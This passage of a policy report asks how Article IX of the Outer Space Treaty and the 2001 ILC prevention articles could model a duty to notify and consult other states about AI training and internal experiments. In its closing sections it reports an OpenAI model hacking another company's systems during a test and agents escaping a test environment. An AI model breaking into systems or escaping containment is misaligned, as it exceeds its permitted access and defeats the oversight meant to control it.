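The two governments could use the same hotline for advance warnings, but they have not publicly promised to. Their statements commit them only to setting it up and do not specify which incidents they must report. EconoTimes adds that nobody has said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The hotline would also work only if both sides answered it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two countries' defence chiefs.

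The dialogue suits consultation better than the incident channel because it does not depend on an emergency. So far, though, the two governments have agreed to discuss risks and benefits in general, and neither has committed to discussing particular experiments. In Caixin, Abiri proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on this would introduce safeguards earlier than an incident channel does, but it could still miss dangers from training and internal experiments.

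### Proposals for prior approval

Some researchers and campaigners want an international body that could refuse permission for a training run. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for AI safety agreements published since 2023 and found that most rely on a compute threshold. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and governments can track the chips. The proposed thresholds vary widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI would begin at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Some proposals have several thresholds. Tolga Bilge's would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

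A fixed threshold would deal with one of the main weaknesses of Article IX, that each state decides whether its own plans are risky. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models unless somebody kept lowering it. Miotti and Wasil suggest reviewing their threshold at least once a year, while other researchers think a review every couple of months may be necessary.

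The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A state would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international body before it started, and hand over the training code. The body could refuse permission or monitor the run. If it did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, unless the body had asked for more time. Lower limits would apply to post-training, the further training that developers give a model after the main run. To prevent secret runs, the draft would also require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a very small number by the standards of AI companies.

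Like Article IX, the rule for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP requires a state to tell others before it acts. But it also contains almost everything that the space negotiators left out, including a clear trigger, a central body and the power to refuse permission. MIRI's draft would also require far more of the leading AI companies than Article IX requires of space agencies. Google's PaLM model passed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, so the ban would stop companies from training anything on the scale of their current models. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

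Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder system in which developers who exceed a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

To use such a power well, the institutes would need a reliable way to tell which models are dangerous, and they do not have one. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe, and a bad result can be just as hard to interpret. For example, a model that answers difficult questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. A body with a veto would have to base its decisions on such evidence, and would probably block some harmless runs and allow some dangerous ones. A duty to consult requires less certainty, because the state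 planning the experiment could share inconclusive evidence and let other governments draw their own conclusions.

| Instrument | Timing | Recipient | Power to stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article IX | Before the activity | States it might affect | None |
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of meeting the criterion or learning that the model will meet it | European Commission | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, but does not license training |
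| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering an incident (24 hours if lives are at imminent risk); internal-risk summaries usually every three months | State Office of Emergency Services; for urgent dangers, an appropriate authority | None; fines for violations |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours for an incident | New York State | None; fines for violations |
| US voluntary testing | Before release | US government; Britain joined some tests in 2024 | None |
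| US-China channel | After an incident begins | The other government | None |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Before the training run | A new international body | Can refuse runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP; larger ones banned |

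## What an Article IX duty for AI would have to specify

Nobody appears to have published a clause-by-clause adaptation of Article IX to AI, so the comparison and suggestions below are this report's own analysis. They also draw on the work of the UN's International Law Commission (2001), a body of lawyers that drafts rules for governments to consider. Its 19 articles on preventing transboundary harm set out a duty to warn in much more detail than Article IX does.

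The 2001 articles do not bind states as a treaty would. The General Assembly only took note of them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023), a history by Pemmaraju, the lawyer who steered the final text through the Commission. By July 2015 states had concluded no treaty based on them, according to the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*. But courts enforce similar duties where a treaty contains them. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled that Uruguay had broken a river treaty by authorising pulp mills without first informing Argentina, though Argentina received no remedy for this beyond the ruling.

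### How the 2001 articles work

First, a state must require its permission for any activity on its territory that risks significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state. This includes private activities and major changes to existing activities. The state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The company normally carries out the assessment, but the state designates an authority to evaluate it and takes responsibility for the conclusions.

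If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the states likely to suffer it and send them the assessment and the technical information behind it. It must then wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to give permission. Any of the states involved can call for consultations, and the others must take part. They agree on a time frame and look for acceptable precautions, weighing factors such as the degree of risk, the value of the activity and the cost of prevention. No state has a veto, as under Article IX, so if they fail to agree, the first state can still go ahead, but it must take the others' interests into account.

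A state that received no notice can ask for it if it documents reasonable grounds to think the activity may endanger it. The other state must then either give notice or explain in writing why it need not. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the two must consult promptly. While they do, the requesting state can ask for precautions and, where appropriate, for a suspension of the activity "for a reasonable period". This procedure fixes the flaw the Lebanese delegate noticed in 1966, which is that nothing in Article IX obliges a state to accept a request.

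### Which activities, and what triggers the duty

Article IX applies to activities in outer space. AI work has no such location, so a treaty would have to name the kinds of work it covers. Training and public release are obvious candidates, but the treaty should also cover internal use, especially when a company uses its own models to automate AI research. In August 2026 the American think tank IFP argued that such automation could produce dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can prepare defences, with less human oversight. It acknowledged that the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggested that AI capabilities had begun to improve faster, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI did not.

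The Commission's rule on major changes would help to cover internal use. One of its examples is the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. By analogy, a company that had used a model only to answer customers' questions would need fresh permission to have it run experiments unsupervised, even if it did no further training.

The 2001 articles would need one amendment, because they cover only harm that follows from an activity's "physical consequences". According to the Commission's commentary, a stockpile of weapons counts because it might explode by accident, but not because somebody might decide to use the weapons. The articles might therefore cover a model that broke into a hospital's network and shut down its equipment, but they might well not cover one that helped a terrorist make a virus, because the harm would depend on the terrorist's decision. An AI treaty should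 replace the "physical consequences" test with a list of the harms the treaty covers.

The trigger for notice is harder to choose. Article IX lets each state judge whether its own plans are risky. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) concedes that its proposal for notice of military AI operations has a similar weakness, because a government could avoid giving notice by never making the finding that triggers it. Part of its answer is to require notice when the government authorises an operation, which is harder to skip.

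The Commission's definition of risk leaves less room for evasion because it depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known. A state that honestly underestimated the danger could still have broken its duty. The definition covers both a low probability of disaster and a high probability of lesser but significant harm. Mineiro's reading of Article IX requires knowledge that the interference would occur, which would exclude many of the AI risks that worry people most.

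A compute threshold would remove most of the discretion. But the Commission decided against listing the covered activities, partly because fast-moving technology would soon make any list out of date. It also thought that risk depends mainly on how and where an activity is carried out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly says of compute limits that much of the danger will probably come from post-training or from the use of finished models.

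Measured capability is closer to what matters, but before training begins, developers can only forecast a model's abilities from earlier models. They can then test it as training proceeds. The AI Incident Reporting Act, an American bill introduced in June 2026, includes a trigger of this kind. According to IFP, it would require reports on internal models that had shown they could materially speed up AI research without prompting.

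The best solution is probably for compute and capability to trigger different duties. A developer that passed a compute threshold would have to assess the risk, and the state would have to notify other states if a forecast or test result showed a dangerous capability. A developer that planned to give a model much more autonomy inside the company would have to do a new assessment, regardless of compute.

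The duty would also have to continue after training began. In the Commission's example, its rules begin to apply to a safe reservoir when an earthquake makes it dangerous. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go further by letting a central body pause a training run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities.

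### Who must know, and who must be told

If states were responsible for their AI companies, as they are for their space companies under Article VI, they would need a way to learn of the companies' plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies tell their government about large training runs in advance. Regulators might later require a risk assessment and eventually approve each run, as they do for rocket launches. Advance notice alone would give a government information to share with other countries.

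Some runs will involve two governments, for example when an American company trains a model in a data centre in the Persian Gulf. The Commission faced a similar problem after the Bhopal disaster, a gas leak at an American-controlled chemical plant in India. Pemmaraju recounts that a 1989 draft would have held the host state accountable only if it knew of the risk or had the means of knowing. A later draft presumed that the state knew unless evidence showed otherwise, which did not satisfy many developing countries.

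The final articles give priority to the state where the activity takes place, whereas Article IX also covers activities planned by a state's nationals. For AI, both the host state and the company's home state should have the duty. The home government may know more about the model, but the host government can send inspectors into the building.

Deciding which states to warn is also difficult. The 2001 articles depend on a state being able to identify who is at risk, such as a neighbour downstream, but a model that can attack computer networks endangers almost every country. *Beyond Bilateral Notification and Consultation* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog post by the law student Advitiya Pathak, argues that international law is beginning to deal with this kind of global harm. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that notice and consultation are particularly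 warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate. Pathak infers that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. Another scholar quoted in the post reads the passage more narrowly. The opinion also does not concern AI, so it offers only an analogy.

A state could send a short notice to every party and a fuller one to states with a particular reason for concern or the expertise to evaluate it. Sending everyone the technical details could spread dangerous knowledge. The short notices could go through a central register, which would have much the same role that the Soviet Union rejected for the UN Secretary-General in 1966.

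### What to disclose, and what happens after an objection

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* would require a government to confirm only that it had reviewed an operation and found it proportionate. This protects secrets, but it would not help another country protect itself, which Mineiro considers the least that consultation should do. The Commission allows states to withhold trade secrets and information vital to national security, but they must still share as much as they can, such as a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm.

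An AI notice could meet that standard by giving the purpose and approximate dates of the work, the dangerous capabilities the developer expects, its plans for testing and containment, and an official to contact. It could leave out the code, the chips' location, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to copy the model.

If another state objected, the developer's government should have to answer in writing before going ahead. The two governments might disagree about the facts, such as whether a test result shows that a model can build a weapon. Article 19 of the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) provides for a fact-finding commission in such cases. Each side appoints one member, and those two choose a neutral chair. If one side refuses to take part,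 the UN Secretary-General can appoint one person to serve as the commission. Its findings are not binding, and a state can demand the commission only after six months without agreement on how to settle the dispute. For AI, governments would need to choose the experts in advance.

### A worked example

An illustrative training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Together the chips deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run takes 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. A hypothetical treaty requires notice within two weeks after a run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and then gives other states six months to reply.

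| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Training begins |
| 3 | The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold |
| 17 | Notice falls due |
| 29 | The run passes 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold |
| 145 | Training ends |
| 200 | The six-month reply period ends |

The notice would arrive when about 12 per cent of the training was done, and other states could still be preparing their replies almost eight weeks after the training had finished. Under the EU's actual rule, this company's two weeks to give notice would start before training began, because the company would already know that the model would pass the threshold.

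Requiring notice and a six-month wait before training would solve the timing problem, but it would take nearly 11 months to get from notice to a finished model, instead of less than five. Some of the wait could overlap with the construction of a data centre. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months, and uses this to recommend four months' notice for leaving an AI treaty. But a company that already had a data centre would just have to wait. A 30-day reply period, as in MIRI's draft, would add only about a fifth to the length of the run. Thirty days is probably enough time to read a short notice and ask questions, but not to do an independent study.

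Now suppose the company finishes training and uses 1,000 of its chips for an internal experiment in which copies of the model spend a week looking for ways into computer networks. At the same speed, the chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the EU's threshold. A rule that counted only training compute would not cover the experiment, because none of this would be training. The company might have given notice of the training run months earlier, before anyone had planned the experiment.

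In July 2026, one of OpenAI's models hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*, 2026). According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. A rule based on capability or autonomy might have required an assessment before the test, but the assessment would have helped only if it had examined whether OpenAI could contain the model.

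### Objections to prior notice

The most serious objection is that notice could reveal secrets and invite sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power will try to disable a rival's AI project if it threatens to give the rival dominance or escape the rival's control. The attacking state might begin with spying and cyberattacks and, in an extreme case, bomb data centres. Advance notice would help it choose when to act. States that test anti-satellite weapons also have secrets to protect, but a training run is exposed to attack for months rather than the minutes such a test takes.

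Much of the reply also comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who think rivals can already spy on most AI companies fairly easily, and that openness would make sabotage less likely by showing which projects pose no threat. They suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a project on site and report only whether it complied with agreed limits, although they call this speculative. This is a good argument for notice about ordinary projects, but a much weaker one for a project that is a bid for dominance, because its government would have strong reasons to hide it.

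Rivals might also use requests for consultation to cause delay, as Listner fears they would in space. The 2001 articles offer some protection, because a state requesting consultation must document its grounds and cannot veto the activity. The danger is that the articles provide for suspension "for a reasonable period" without a fixed limit. Stopping the example run for one week would lose 16.8 million chip-hours, unless the company could use the chips for something else. A treaty could cap suspensions at a few weeks and require new evidence for a second request.

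A low threshold could flood governments with notices. The chips in the example would pass 10²² FLOP, the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft, in about four minutes. Listner makes a similar complaint about the word "potentially" in Article IX. Sending abroad only the notices that a risk assessment justified would reduce the volume. But it would return some discretion to the state planning the work, so other states would need the right to challenge a decision not to notify them.

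Compliance would be harder to verify than in space, where other countries can watch launches and track debris. From outside a data centre, a dangerous experiment is hard to distinguish from routine work. The Biological Weapons Convention relied on consultation without inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite the convention, until defectors exposed it. IFP wants the US government to fund technology for verifying AI agreements. Such technology might eventually work for large training runs, but small internal experiments would remain easy to hide. Without better verification, a duty to consult could still help governments that wanted to avoid accidents and misunderstandings, but it would not catch those determined to cheat.

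National territory is no legal barrier to a duty to consult about AI, even though a data centre stands on one country's land and no country owns outer space. International law has long dealt with harm that crosses borders. In the Trail Smelter case, a tribunal held that Canada had to make sure that fumes from a Canadian smelter did no damage in the American state of Washington. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harm is inherent in the way companies build and distribute AI. Governments may still be more reluctant to accept a duty to consult about work they already control than about what they do in space.

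Finally, consultation alone does not stop a dangerous AI training run, just as it does not stop a dangerous experiment in space. The value of a warning depends on what its recipients can do with it. If a new model is good at breaking into networks, other countries can repair their software before its release. If it could help someone make a virus, they can improve their surveillance for outbreaks. They can do much less to prepare for a highly capable system that its developer cannot control, so somebody would need the power to halt the work. Halting is at least technically possible. OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a closed test environment in September 2026 (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). But OpenAI made that decision itself, and a duty modelled on Article IX would not let another country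 make it.
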